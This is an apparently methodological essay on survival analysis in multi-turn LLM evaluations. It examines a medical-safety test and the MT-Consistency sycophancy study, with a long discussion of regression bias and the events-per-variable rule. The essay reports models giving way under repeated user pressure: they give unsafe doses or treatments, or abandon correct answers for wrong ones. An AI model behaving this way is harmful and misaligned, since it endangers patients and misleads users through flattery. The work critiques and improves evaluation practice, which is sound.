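Eight models each went through all 500 scenarios, which produced 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, leaky or unsafe. An unsafe reply recommends or confirms a treatment, gives a dose, suggests a substitute or helps the user obtain the medicine, even if it also contains a warning. A leaky reply gives relevant information about medicines but does none of these things. Failure is the first unsafe reply, and the horizon is three turns. Every conversation ran for all three turns, so the only censoring is at the horizon.

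Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing the judge's labels, then settled their disagreements. The judge matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies. Most of its errors were missed failures. It found a failure in 264 of the 400 conversations, while the physicians found one in 282.

### From a collapse rate to hazards

The first reply was safe in 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations, and 1,789 of these later became unsafe. Jamil and Schmitt call this a collapse, and the collapse rate is 1,789/2,915, or 61.4%.

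This rate combines two hazards. At the second turn, 1,565 of the 2,915 conversations failed, a hazard of 53.7%. That left 1,350 conversations, of which 224 failed at the third turn, a hazard of 16.6%. The two multiply back to the collapse rate:

1 − (1 − 0.537) × (1 − 0.166) = 0.614

The fall from 54% to 17% does not show that models grow more careful, since the conversations most likely to fail may have failed early and dropped out of the count. At the third turn, 53.1% of replies were unsafe. The 16.6% figure is lower because it excludes conversations that had already failed, where most of those unsafe replies occurred.

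Jamil and Schmitt also report how often each model produced each of the 27 possible sequences of three labels. These counts are enough to rebuild every at-risk set from the first turn onwards. The rebuilt sets are slightly larger than the study's denominators because 31 conversations began with a leaky reply, which does not count as a failure.

| Model | Hazard, turn 1 | At risk, turn 2 | Hazard, turn 2 | At risk, turn 3 | Hazard, turn 3 | Failed by turn 3 | Collapse rate |
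|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 426 | 21.6% | 334 | 3.6% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 419 | 35.1% | 272 | 6.3% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 400 | 43.8% | 225 | 8.4% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 398 | 58.0% | 167 | 22.8% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 331 | 63.1% | 122 | 21.3% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 376 | 66.5% | 126 | 46.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
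| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 225 | 67.1% | 74 | 36.5% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 371 | 88.9% | 41 | 65.9% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The absolute figures depend on the settings. Jamil and Schmitt ran most of these models twice, and GPT-5.4's collapse rate was 17.7 points lower in the second run, which used more uniform settings.

### How the filter changes the mix

All eight models started with the same 500 prompts, but each model's collapse rate covers just the conversations it began safely, 219 for Llama and 418 for Grok. A smaller denominator only makes a rate less precise. The larger problem is that a model's early failures remove hard prompts from its later results, which also distorts late hazard ratios.

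Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini show the pattern this could produce. Gemini failed less often at the first turn (25.8% vs. 33.8%) but collapsed more often afterwards (96.2% vs. 70.9%). Jamil and Schmitt conclude from cases like this that setting a boundary and keeping it are separate capabilities.

Selection alone can create such a gap. Suppose a test has 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones, and that after a safe first turn, any model later fails on 5% of the easy prompts and 50% of the hard ones. Model A passes all 100 at the first turn, while model B fails on 30 of the hard ones.

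| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at turn 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Easy prompts remaining | 60 | 60 |
| Hard prompts remaining | 40 | 10 |
| Later failures on easy prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Later failures on hard prompts | 20 | 5 |
| Later failure rate | 23/100 = 23% | 8/70 = 11% |
| Failures over the whole conversation | 23% | 38% |

After the first turn, the two models behave identically on each kind of prompt, but A's failure rate in those later turns is twice B's. A is still the safer model over the whole conversation.

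*The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes the same problem in randomized medical trials, but the effect can be small. In a worked example from *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, a treatment halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for those without. After four years, about 18% of untreated patients have relapsed or died, and by the fifth year the hazard ratio for all patients combined has moved only from 0.50 to 0.51 (calculated from the example's figures). The simulations in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* show that the bias depends jointly on how common high-risk patients are and how many patients survive. In the medical safety test, Llama lost 55% of its conversations at the first turn alone, so there is much more room for selection than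 in the worked example.

### Selection or a real difference?

Selection matters only if the prompts that cause first-turn failures also tend to cause later ones. The results by type of illness suggest a moderate link. For abdominal emergencies, 9.8% of first replies were unsafe, and 54.0% of the conversations that started safely later collapsed. For complicated sexually transmitted infections, the figures were 43.0% and 68.3%. Across the ten types, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.7. This may understate the link, because stronger models account for more of the remaining conversations in the types with many early failures.

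All four pairs of models that change order between the first-turn rate and the collapse rate also fit the selection explanation. In each pair, the model that moves ahead on the collapse rate is GPT-5.4 Mini or Llama, the two models with the most first-turn failures.

The published counts allow a stricter check. If Gemini passed every prompt that GPT-5.4 Mini passed, it has 42 extra conversations (369 versus 327). Under that assumption, the effect of selection is largest if Gemini later failed in all 42. Removing them then gives Gemini a collapse rate of (355 − 42)/(369 − 42), or 95.7%, which is almost unchanged. The same calculation for all four pairs gives the following results.

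| Model with fewer first-turn failures | Collapse rate | After removing the extra conversations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2% | 95.7% | GPT-5.4 Mini, 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.9% | 79.5% | GPT-5.4 Mini, 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2% | 93.6% | Llama 4 Maverick, 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.9% | 69.4% | Llama 4 Maverick, 79.5% |

Three of the four differences remain. Selection alone could explain the fourth, and DeepSeek might even be more persistent than Llama on the prompts that Llama passed. The order of these two models was already uncertain in Jamil and Schmitt's analysis, where each kept its rank in only about 79% of resamples.

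The first assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because each model probably passed some prompts on which the other failed. But the conclusion that Gemini has a higher collapse rate than GPT-5.4 Mini under this test's conditions does not depend on it. GPT-5.4 Mini stayed safe throughout 95 conversations, and Gemini throughout only 14. For the two to have equal collapse rates on the prompts that both passed, at least 81 of those 95 prompts would have to be ones that Gemini did not pass at the first turn. Gemini did not pass 131 of the 500 prompts, so if its early failures were unrelated to GPT-5.4 Mini's behaviour, about 25 of the 95 would be among them, far fewer than 81. If the same prompts are hard for both models, the number would be lower still.

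Gemini's lower first-turn failure rate is less certain. In the physicians' sample of 50 conversations per model, the judge found ten unsafe first replies from Gemini, while the physicians found 14. Both found 16 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so Gemini's advantage in the sample shrinks from 12 percentage points to four. When the judge misses an unsafe first reply, it undercounts first-turn failures and also adds a conversation that has already failed to the at-risk set, where it may then count as a collapse. The sample still supports the collapse rates. By the physicians' labels, all 36 of Gemini's safe starts collapsed, as did 24 of GPT-5.4 Mini's 33.

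### Starting the curve at the first turn

The simplest remedy is to drop the filter and count a first-turn failure like any other. Every model's survival curve then includes the same 500 prompts. In the invented example, this puts A ahead of B, with failure rates of 23% and 38%. In the medical test, Gemini fails in 97.2% of conversations and GPT-5.4 Mini in 80.8%. Jamil and Schmitt also report these figures, but they warn against ranking models by collapse rate alone.

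*MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether models agree with unsafe medical views when patients press them to. It plots its results this way, with unsafe agreement as the failure. Of the replies to the initial question, 5.9% were unsafe, and this rose to 58.5% after the first pressure message. A filter on the first turn would therefore have removed few conversations and could have distorted the comparison only slightly.

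Even when every conversation is counted from the first turn, the ranking can depend on the measure. Gemini has failed more often than Llama by turn 3, but Llama fails much earlier. Gemini does better on restricted mean survival time, with 0.85 failure-free turns out of three compared with Llama's 0.69. Which measure is more useful depends on how long real users persist. If most people ask once and stop, Llama's 55% failure rate at the first turn matters more than Gemini's higher failure rate by turn 3.

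The curve also measures something somewhat different from the collapse rate. In a safety test this hardly matters, because dangerous advice does the same harm at turn 1 as at turn 2. It matters more for factual questions, where a wrong first answer shows ignorance and a later switch shows weakness under pressure. Adding the two together hides how common each is. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) avoids this by reporting conversations that started with a correct answer separately from those that started with a wrong one. When the two models started with a correct answer, pushback made them switch to a wrong one in more than 40% of cases. When they started with a wrong answer, the same pushback led them to the correct one in only 17 of 136 cases for Qwen and 19 of 136 for Llama. An evaluator who discards the conversations that started with a wrong answer can't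 see that the models' switches are mostly for the worse.

### Using only the prompts that every model passed

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures how often five models that accept images give way to a user's mistaken view. It keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, so each model has its own set. A second comparison removes this difference in prompts by using only the 126 questions that all five answered correctly. Every model gave way less often on those questions than on its own set.

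This loss of failures is the main drawback. The shared set contains only prompts easy enough that even the weakest model started safely, so it provides little evidence about harder ones. In the medical test, the shared set can't exceed Llama's 219 safe starts. If first-turn failures were independent between models, it would contain only about 34 prompts. At Grok's collapse rate of 24.4%, 34 prompts would yield about eight failures instead of 102, and the relative standard error would rise from 9% to about 30%. The collapse rate would probably also be lower on these easier prompts, leaving even fewer failures.

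The shared set also depends on which models are compared. Adding Llama to a comparison of Grok and Claude Sonnet would remove more than half of the prompts, even though the difference between those two doesn't depend on Llama. Comparing the models in pairs keeps more prompts, but each pair then has a different set, and the results may not combine into one ranking.

Two models that pass the same prompt may differ in how narrowly they pass. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's own answer leads a wrong answer before the user suggests the wrong one. A model with a larger lead changes its answer less often, even if the user's suggestion affects it just as much. The paper therefore sorts each model's questions into five equal groups by lead and compares different suggestions within each group. This method would suit a study of why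 models change their answers. It seems less suitable for choosing a safe model, because a narrow refusal is a weakness of the model, and adjusting for it would hide that weakness from the evaluator.

### Standardizing by difficulty

Standardizing keeps all the safe starts but gives every model the same mix of prompts. The evaluator sorts the prompts into classes by difficulty, calculates each model's later failure rate within each class, and averages the rates using the same weights for every model. For model B in the invented example, with weights of 60% and 40%:

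0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

This equals A's rate, as it should. But B's rate on hard prompts is now based on ten conversations and has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 8 for A. If B had failed on all 40 hard prompts at the first turn, there would be no hard-prompt rate for B to put into the formula.

The result depends on how well the classes are chosen. Type of illness would be a poor basis for them in the medical test, because the wording of the follow-up matters far more. When the first reply was safe, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe if the user mentioned what someone with similar symptoms had received, compared with 21.5% if the user asked what to request at a pharmacy. It might be better to define the classes by both the wording and the number of models that failed on the same prompt at the first turn. That number should exclude the two models being compared,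 since their own failures would otherwise help decide which prompts count as hard. The calculation requires a label for every model on every prompt, but the public dataset contains the prompts without the labels, and Jamil and Schmitt report results by illness and by wording only for all eight models together.

Jamil and Schmitt suggest avoiding the filter by changing the test itself. An evaluator could write one safe first reply for each prompt, insert it into every model's conversation, and start counting at the second turn. All 500 conversations would then be at risk for every model, with no loss of failures. The test would be somewhat less realistic, because a model may be more likely to abandon a refusal that it did not write. It would also include prompts that the model would never have refused on its own. This is probably the best available design for measuring persistence alone, and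 a report can also include the curve from the first turn to show how often users would receive unsafe advice.

### Printing the at-risk counts

With any method, readers need to see how many conversations each estimate is based on. *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research* describes the usual solution, a table beneath the survival curve showing the number still at risk in each group at regular times. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests, as a rule of thumb, ending the plot where fewer than five patients remain in any group.

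Gemini still had 41 conversations at the third turn, so the rule would not shorten its curve. But its hazard of 65.9% at that turn has a 95% Wilson interval from 50% to 78%, while Grok's hazard of 3.6%, based on 334 conversations, has an interval from 2% to 6%. At-risk counts show this difference in precision, but they don't correct for a difference in prompts. Two models could each have 300 conversations left with only half of their prompts in common, so a study that filters on the first reply should also report how many prompts each pair of models shares.

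## Nine models in one regression: the MT-Consistency study

Li and colleagues put conversations with nine language models into a single regression but don't report how many conversations or failures each model had. They posted the first version of the paper in October 2025 and the fourth in February 2026, and presented it as a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The conversations use MT-Consistency, a dataset of 700 multiple-choice questions that Li, Miao and colleagues introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (2025). The questions cover 39 subjects at four levels of difficulty. The eight challenges that follow a correct answer include the question "Are you sure?", a challenge from a supposed expert, and a message that appears to agree with the model but names a wrong answer. No conversation is abandoned early, so the only censoring is at turn 8. The nine models include GPT-4o, Claude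 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which their developers have since replaced.

### How many conversations there were

Li and colleagues report 36,951 turns in total. Nine models and 700 questions would give 6,300 conversations if every first answer were correct. In *Firm or Fickle?*, six older models answered 73% of the questions correctly on average, and at that rate about 4,600 conversations would remain. (The filter also gives each model its own set of questions, as in the medical safety test.)

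Dividing 36,951 turns by 4,600 conversations gives 8.0 turns each, the full length of a conversation. The average number of turns at risk should be well below eight, because many conversations fail early. The total therefore probably includes turns after the first failure, although the newer models may also have given more correct first answers. If it does include those turns, using 36,951 as the number of turns at risk would give a hazard that is too low.

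A second count is hard to reconcile with the first. Li and colleagues also test a monitor that estimates the risk of failure during a conversation and raises an alert when the risk is high. They write that it flags most failing conversations several turns in advance, with few false alerts. The test has 140 conversations, 88 failed and 52 censored. But the study sets aside 20% of all conversations for testing, which should be at least 900 across nine models. Perhaps the test has one conversation for each of 140 questions, since 140 is exactly a fifth of the 700 questions. It can hardly be a fifth of one model's conversations, because that model would have needed a correct first answer to all 700 questions.

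If the 140 conversations were spread evenly over the nine models, each model would have about ten failures, too few to show whether the monitor works for that model. The overall false-alert rate is also imprecise. If ten of the 52 censored conversations set off an alert, the rate would be 19%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 32%.

### Two kinds of regression

A survival regression relates the time of failure to facts about the conversation, called covariates. Here the covariates are the subject, difficulty, length of the user's message, language model, and three measures of drift, Li and colleagues' term for how far the user's messages shift in meaning.

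The most common survival regression is the Cox proportional hazards model, which David Cox published in 1972. It multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the covariates:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(t) can take any shape over the turns. Each exp(β) is a hazard ratio. If x₁ is 1 for GPT-4o and 0 for the other models, and β₁ is 0.69, then exp(β₁) is about 2, so GPT-4o has about twice the hazard of the reference model at every turn.

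To estimate the ratios, the method compares each failed conversation with all those at risk at the same turn. Suppose 30 conversations with model A and 20 with model B are at risk, and B's hazard is r times A's. If one conversation fails, the probability that it is a particular one of B's is r / (30 + 20r). The method multiplies these probabilities over all failures and chooses the r that maximizes the product. A censored conversation appears only in the denominators, for as long as it is at risk.

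An accelerated failure time (AFT) regression works on the time itself:

log T = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + σε

T is the turn of failure, and ε is random variation whose distribution the researcher chooses. A coefficient of −0.69 halves the time to failure, so a median of six turns becomes three. The chosen distribution fixes the general shape of the hazard, which the Cox regression leaves open. Li and colleagues try three common distributions, the Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic. Pang (2020), in *Flexible Accelerated Failure Time modeling of multivariable time-to-event data*, warns that the right distribution is often hard to specify with real data.

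The study's Cox regression uses a new drift value at every turn, while its AFT regression uses one summary of drift for the whole conversation.

### What failed and censored conversations contribute

An AFT regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. The quantity it maximizes is the right-censored likelihood, a product over all conversations:

L = ∏ f(tᵢ)^δᵢ × S(tᵢ)^(1 − δᵢ)

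Here tᵢ is the last turn at which conversation i was at risk, and δᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it was censored. A conversation that failed at turn 4 contributes f(4), the probability of failing at turn 4. A conversation censored at turn 8 contributes only S(8), the probability of getting past turn 8 without failing.

With a constant hazard p per turn, the two contributions are easy to write out. A failure at turn 4 contributes (1 − p)³p, for three turns passed and one failed. A conversation that passes all eight turns contributes (1 − p)⁸. The ten conversations worked through by hand earlier had four failures and 53 turns passed, so their likelihood is

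L = p⁴(1 − p)⁵³

This is largest at p = 4/57, or 7.0%, the same hazard as before. Censored conversations always lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on how many turns they lasted.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

Li and colleagues fit nine regressions on 80% of the conversations and test them on the rest. The table shows six of the nine. The random survival forest averages many decision trees and does not require a constant hazard ratio or a chosen distribution.

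| Regression | Covariates | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 21 | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, drift effects by model | 53 | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 12 | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal AFT | 12 | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT, drift effects by model | 53 | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 53 | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The C-index measures how well the regression ranks conversations by risk. It is the share of pairs with a known order of failure in which the regression assigned the higher risk to the conversation that failed first. Random guessing gives 0.5. Pairs of two censored conversations are excluded because nobody knows which would have failed first.

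The Brier score measures the error in the estimated survival probabilities. At each turn, it is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the conversation has not yet failed and 0 if it has. The integrated score is the average over the eight turns, and lower is better.

Li and colleagues conclude that the AFT regressions are best on both the C-index and the Brier score. But with the same 53 covariates, the Cox regression has a C-index of 0.868 and the Weibull AFT regression has one of 0.869, so almost all of the AFT advantage is in the Brier score.

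The Cox regression ranks 86% of pairs correctly, but its Brier score of 0.344 is surprisingly bad. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every conversation at every turn would give a better score, 0.25.

### A perfect score at turn 8

The scores by turn show where the difference arises.

| Turn | Cox | Log-normal AFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.259 |
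| 4 | 0.366 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.256 |
| 6 | 0.432 | 0.209 |
| 7 | 0.446 | 0.116 |
| 8 | 0.446 | 0.000 |

The last three turns account for about three quarters of the gap. Li and colleagues take the low late scores as a sign that AFT regressions capture how conversations deteriorate. Censoring is another possible explanation, and one less favorable to the regressions. The paper does not discuss it; it is an inference from the paper's figures.

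A score of 0.000 at turn 8 means that the log-normal regression predicted almost no chance of survival for the conversations that failed and near-certain survival for any others included in the score. This is hard to believe, because the same regression scored worse than a constant prediction of 50% at turns 3 to 5. It would also have to distinguish a conversation that failed at turn 8 from one that survived it, although both had received eight challenges.

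The score at turn 8 more likely included only failures. The usual calculation for censored data counts the conversations that have failed by a given turn and those still under observation after it, and leaves out any censored by then. Observation ended at turn 8, so every survivor would drop out of the score for that turn, and a forecast that every conversation fails would be perfect.

The 140 conversations in the monitoring test show how much this could matter. Of these, 52, or 37%, had no failure.

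| Forecast of survival to turn 8 | Brier score, all 140 | Brier score, 88 failures only |
|---|---|---|
| 37% for every conversation | 0.233 | 0.138 |
| 0% for every conversation | 0.371 | 0 |

The first forecast is better when all the conversations count, but leaving out the survivors makes the second score better. The Cox score of 0.446 would likewise mean that the regression predicted about a two-thirds chance of survival for the failed conversations (√0.446 = 0.67). This could be far too optimistic, or partly justified if many similar conversations did survive, and we can't tell which from a score that leaves out the survivors.

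Without turn 8, the average would be 0.329 for the Cox regression and 0.206 for the log-normal one, so turn 8 alone does not explain the gap. But survivors may be missing from the earlier scores too. If every conversation failed, with failures spread evenly over the eight turns and the same forecast for each conversation, the scores would be 0.11, 0.19, 0.23, 0.25, 0.23, 0.19, 0.11 and 0, which is close to the log-normal column. If 37% of conversations survived instead, the score at turn 7 would be about 0.25, not 0.11.

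In a test like this one, the evaluator can fix the problem by counting every censored conversation as a survivor at turn 8, because each one completed that turn without a failure.

### The proportional-hazards checks

Li and colleagues use Schoenfeld residuals to check the Cox regression's assumption that hazard ratios are constant. For each failure, the residual is the failed conversation's covariate value minus the average the regression predicts among the conversations at risk. If the hazard ratio is constant, the residuals show no trend over the turns.

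The check shows a trend for drift between consecutive messages, with a p-value of 0.032 in the smaller Cox regression and 0.021 in the larger. The p-values for drift between a message and the preceding conversation are borderline, at 0.067 and 0.045. The clearest violation is in the model-specific drift effects, with a p-value of 0.003. Of the six groups of covariates, only this one would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.008. A single hazard ratio for a model's sensitivity to drift is therefore an average over turns, and it depends partly on when that model's failures occur.

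The published results have no row showing whether the hazard ratios between the nine models are constant, which a reader comparing the models would also want to know.

Li and colleagues argue that these violations explain why the AFT regressions do better. This can't be the reason for the Weibull regression. Writing μ for the sum of the covariate terms and k for 1/σ, the Weibull hazard in the paper's appendix rearranges to

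h(t) = k × t^(k − 1) × exp(−kμ)

The covariates appear only in the last factor, which doesn't involve t. Changing a covariate therefore multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn, which is the proportional-hazards assumption again. The Weibull regression assumes constant hazard ratios, as the Cox regression does, and restricts the baseline more, yet its Brier score is about half as large. This suggests that the difference comes from the scoring or from how the two regressions use drift.

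### Fifty-three parameters and no counts by model

The smaller Cox regression has 21 parameters. The listed covariates account for all of them if each categorical covariate has one reference category: six for the seven subject groups, three for the four difficulty levels, eight for the nine models, three for drift and one for message length.

The larger regression adds 32 parameters so that drift can affect each model differently. Three kinds of drift and eight models would need only 24, so the other eight probably allow message length to have a separate effect for each model as well.

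Fifty-three parameters are not many for the full dataset, which probably has around 50 failures per parameter (the events per variable). But pooling the models barely improves the estimates of the 32 extra effects. For example, almost all the information about GPT-4o's sensitivity to drift comes from GPT-4o's own failures, not from those of the other eight models.

For a covariate measured in standard deviations, a model's log hazard ratio has a standard error of about 1/√d, where d is the model's number of failures. With 300 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 11% below the estimated hazard ratio to 12% above it. With 15 failures, it runs from about 40% below to 66% above. The real intervals would be wider because the three measures of drift overlap.

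Readers can't apply this rule because the survival study doesn't give conversations or failures by model in its text or tables, and its figure on drift shows only hazard ratios. *Firm or Fickle?* covers six older models, some of which are also in the later study, and its results at least set lower limits on their failure counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first answered about 595 of the 700 questions correctly but only 340 after the fourth challenge, so at least 255 of its conversations had failed by then. GPT-4o went from about 546 correct answers to 487, so at least 59 had failed.

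The true numbers could be much higher, because models also return to the right answer. Claude's correct answers rose from 340 after the fourth challenge to 449 after the fifth. Accuracy at each turn counts only the answers that are correct at that moment, so it doesn't show how many conversations have failed for the first time.

The same paper also reports the average turn at which a model first changes between right and wrong, but its definition is inconsistent for conversations with no change. They count as 9 in the formula, one more than the horizon, but as −1 in the sentence explaining it. With −1, a model that never changed would have the lowest possible average and look the least stable. GPT-4o's average is 6.84. If unchanged conversations counted as −1, at most 13% of its conversations could have been unchanged, even if every change came at turn 8. The researchers therefore probably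 used 9, which makes the average one more than the mean number of turns before any change. The average still doesn't give a count of failures, partly because it includes changes from wrong to right.

These limits matter for the largest effect in the survival study. Li and colleagues give hazard ratios for sudden drift of 1.2 for Gemini, 2.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, 2.8 for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 4.6 for GPT-4o. In *Firm or Fickle?*, GPT-4o was the steadiest of the six models. If it again had few failures, the highest ratio is based on one of the smallest failure counts, and extreme estimates are most likely to arise by chance when counts are small. *Firm or Fickle?* links to a public repository with its code and data, which may let readers count first failures for the older models. A table with one row for each of the nine models would be enough to report these counts for the survival study.

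### Drift that grows with survival

Li and colleagues measure drift by converting each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two consecutive user messages, so identical messages have a drift of 0. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values up to the current turn. Since the challenges follow fixed templates, much of this drift presumably comes from switching between templates.

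Surprisingly, the study found that sudden drift raises the hazard while cumulative drift lowers it (hazard ratios of about 0.2 to 0.8). Li and colleagues suggest that models may adapt to shifts after withstanding several.

In the AFT regressions, cumulative drift could look protective for the simpler reason that longer conversations accumulate more of it. This is again an inference, not a finding of the paper. Suppose each new message adds 0.3 to cumulative drift and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total of 0.3, because the first turn counts as zero, and one that lasts all eight turns has 2.1. A regression on these totals would find that conversations with more drift last longer, and so make drift look protective. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias.

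This bias disappears if the researchers added up drift over all eight messages, including those after a failure, because every conversation's total then has the same number of terms. The count of 36,951 turns suggests that they recorded turns after a failure, but the paper says only that the AFT covariates summarize the conversation.

The published hazard ratios for cumulative drift come from the Cox regression, which avoids the problem of length because it updates drift at every turn. At turn 5, it compares a failed conversation only with others that have also reached turn 5. All of them have received five challenges, so none can have higher drift just because it survived longer. However, Li and colleagues say in an appendix that the Cox ratios for drift are mainly descriptive, and they base their main conclusions on the other regressions.

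Two other problems affect the Cox result. One is selection, as in the medical safety test. The conversations that survive a lot of sudden drift may be mostly those in which the model had high confidence in its answer, and their hazard would be low even without adaptation.

The other problem is that cumulative drift at a given turn already includes the drift of the latest message, so a sudden shift changes both covariates at once. If the two hazard ratios are 2 and 0.5, a one-unit shift multiplies the hazard by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and has no net effect. For Gemini, the ratio for sudden drift is 1.2 and the ratio for cumulative drift is at most about 0.8. If both use the same unit, their product is at most about 0.96, so a sudden shift would not raise Gemini's hazard.

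Another passage of the paper seems to contradict the protective effect. It divides conversations into risk groups and describes the high-risk group as the quarter with the most cumulative drift. That group has a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 in the low-risk group. If cumulative drift were protective, the high-risk group should last longest. But the groups may be based on each regression's estimated risk, since the results table lists them separately for each regression.

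## Ten failures per parameter: the rule and the simulations that tested it

Medical researchers often follow a rule that a regression needs at least ten events for every parameter it estimates, known as ten events per variable (EPV). By this rule, Li and colleagues' 21-parameter Cox regression needs at least 210 failures, and the 53-parameter one needs at least 530.

In logistic regression, the events are whichever outcome is rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 486 of its 500 conversations in the medical safety test, so a logistic regression predicting failure in those conversations would have 14 events, the conversations without a failure.

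### Where the number ten comes from

The rule rests mainly on two simulation studies by one group of researchers. *Importance of events per independent variable in proportional hazards regression analysis* (1995) tested Cox regression, and *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable* (Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, 1996) tested logistic regression. Both measured how accurately a regression estimates each variable's effect, not how well it predicts.

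The two studies used the same trial of 673 heart patients, of whom 252 died. With seven predictors of death, such as diabetes and a history of heart failure, the full data had 36 deaths per predictor. The researchers treated the coefficients from the full data as the true values. They generated 500 artificial data sets at each of six EPV levels (2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and compared the coefficients from these data sets with the true values. In the logistic study, every data set had 673 patients and only the number of deaths changed, from 14 at an EPV of 2 to 175 at an EPV of 25.

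Above 10 events per variable (EPV), the logistic coefficients were within about 10% of the truth on average. At an EPV of 2, the average coefficient was 30% too large for heart failure and 40% too large for the number of diseased arteries. For every predictor, more than a third of the individual estimates were off by over 100%, so they either had the wrong sign or were more than twice the true size. The calculation failed to converge on an answer in over a fifth of the data sets.

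These results do not single out ten as a threshold. The researchers tested no values between 5 and 10, and at 5 the logistic regression converged in 497 of 500 data sets and the 90% intervals contained the true value about 91% of the time. Even at 25, more than a fifth of the estimates for two of the predictors were off by over 100%. The Cox study found similar problems below ten and calls ten the "most prudent" value, but says a single boundary is hard to choose.

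Peduzzi and colleagues also point out that their simulations came from a single data set and included no interactions. The 32 extra parameters in the 53-parameter regression are all interactions.

Later simulations of effect estimates gave conflicting results. In *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) simulated Cox and logistic regressions and found acceptable bias and confidence interval coverage in many settings with fewer than ten events per variable (EPV). Other features of the data mattered at least as much as EPV. The two researchers suggest relaxing the rule especially when the extra variables serve only to check for confounding, as when an evaluator adds subject and difficulty to a regression to see whether the hazard ratio between two models changes. But Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) found substantial problems in simulated logistic regressions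 even when EPV was above ten.

### A model that never fails

Much of the disagreement comes from data sets in which one group has no events at all. Suppose model A has 300 conversations and model B has 200, and ten of A's fail but none of B's. Let r be B's hazard divided by A's. In the Cox likelihood, each of A's failures contributes a probability of about

1 / (300 + 200r)

This ignores the small change in the at-risk set as conversations fail. A smaller r always gives a larger probability, so the likelihood keeps rising as r approaches zero.

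| Hazard ratio r | log r | Likelihood relative to its upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.99 |

The regression estimates log r, which has no lower limit, and the estimate falls towards minus infinity. The software stops when another step barely improves the likelihood, perhaps at log r = −15. It then calculates the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at that point. The curve is almost flat there, so the standard error is about 700.

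Dividing −15 by 700 gives −0.02, so the software reports a p-value of 0.98, which suggests no evidence of a difference. But if the two hazards were equal, all ten failures would fall on A only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of the time. A 95% interval based on the likelihood does reflect this evidence. It runs from 0 to 0.32, because any larger r fits the data significantly worse than r = 0.

Statisticians call this separation, or monotone likelihood in Cox regression. It can affect a single parameter even when every model has some failures. GPT-4o-mini had no labelled failure in at least 49 of the 64 conditions of the delayed-reward test, so a regression with a separate GPT-4o-mini parameter for each condition would show separation in most of them. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends looking for extremely large standard errors as a simple and robust check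 in logistic regression.

### Why the simulations disagreed

Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) found in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* that the earlier simulations differed in how they handled separation. Researchers usually discard separated data sets, which hides part of the bias because the association looks strongest in those data sets.

Their own study examines effect estimates in logistic regression across 465 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets for each. One scenario had four events, four non-events and a true log odds ratio of 1.39. Its average bias ranged from 0.19 to 41.3, depending on how the researchers detected and removed separated data sets. Changing only the point at which the software stops searching moved the average bias from 0.86 to 41.3.

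Van Smeden and colleagues also ran scenarios in which separation almost never occurs. Coefficients were still too far from zero, by 8.4% on average at 6 to 10 events per variable (31% in the worst scenario) and by 2.9% at 20 to 30. At the same number of events per variable, the bias was smaller when there were more non-events. This is mildly reassuring for studies of reliable language models, which usually have many successful conversations and few failures. The bias was also smaller when the regression had more variables. Fifteen events per variable means 15 events with one variable and 60 with four, so a fixed ratio requires the fewest events in the smallest regressions, where the bias is largest. They conclude that the evidence for the rule is weak.

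### Firth's correction

The same study tested a correction that David Firth proposed in 1993. It adds a term to the log-likelihood:

log L*(β) = log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

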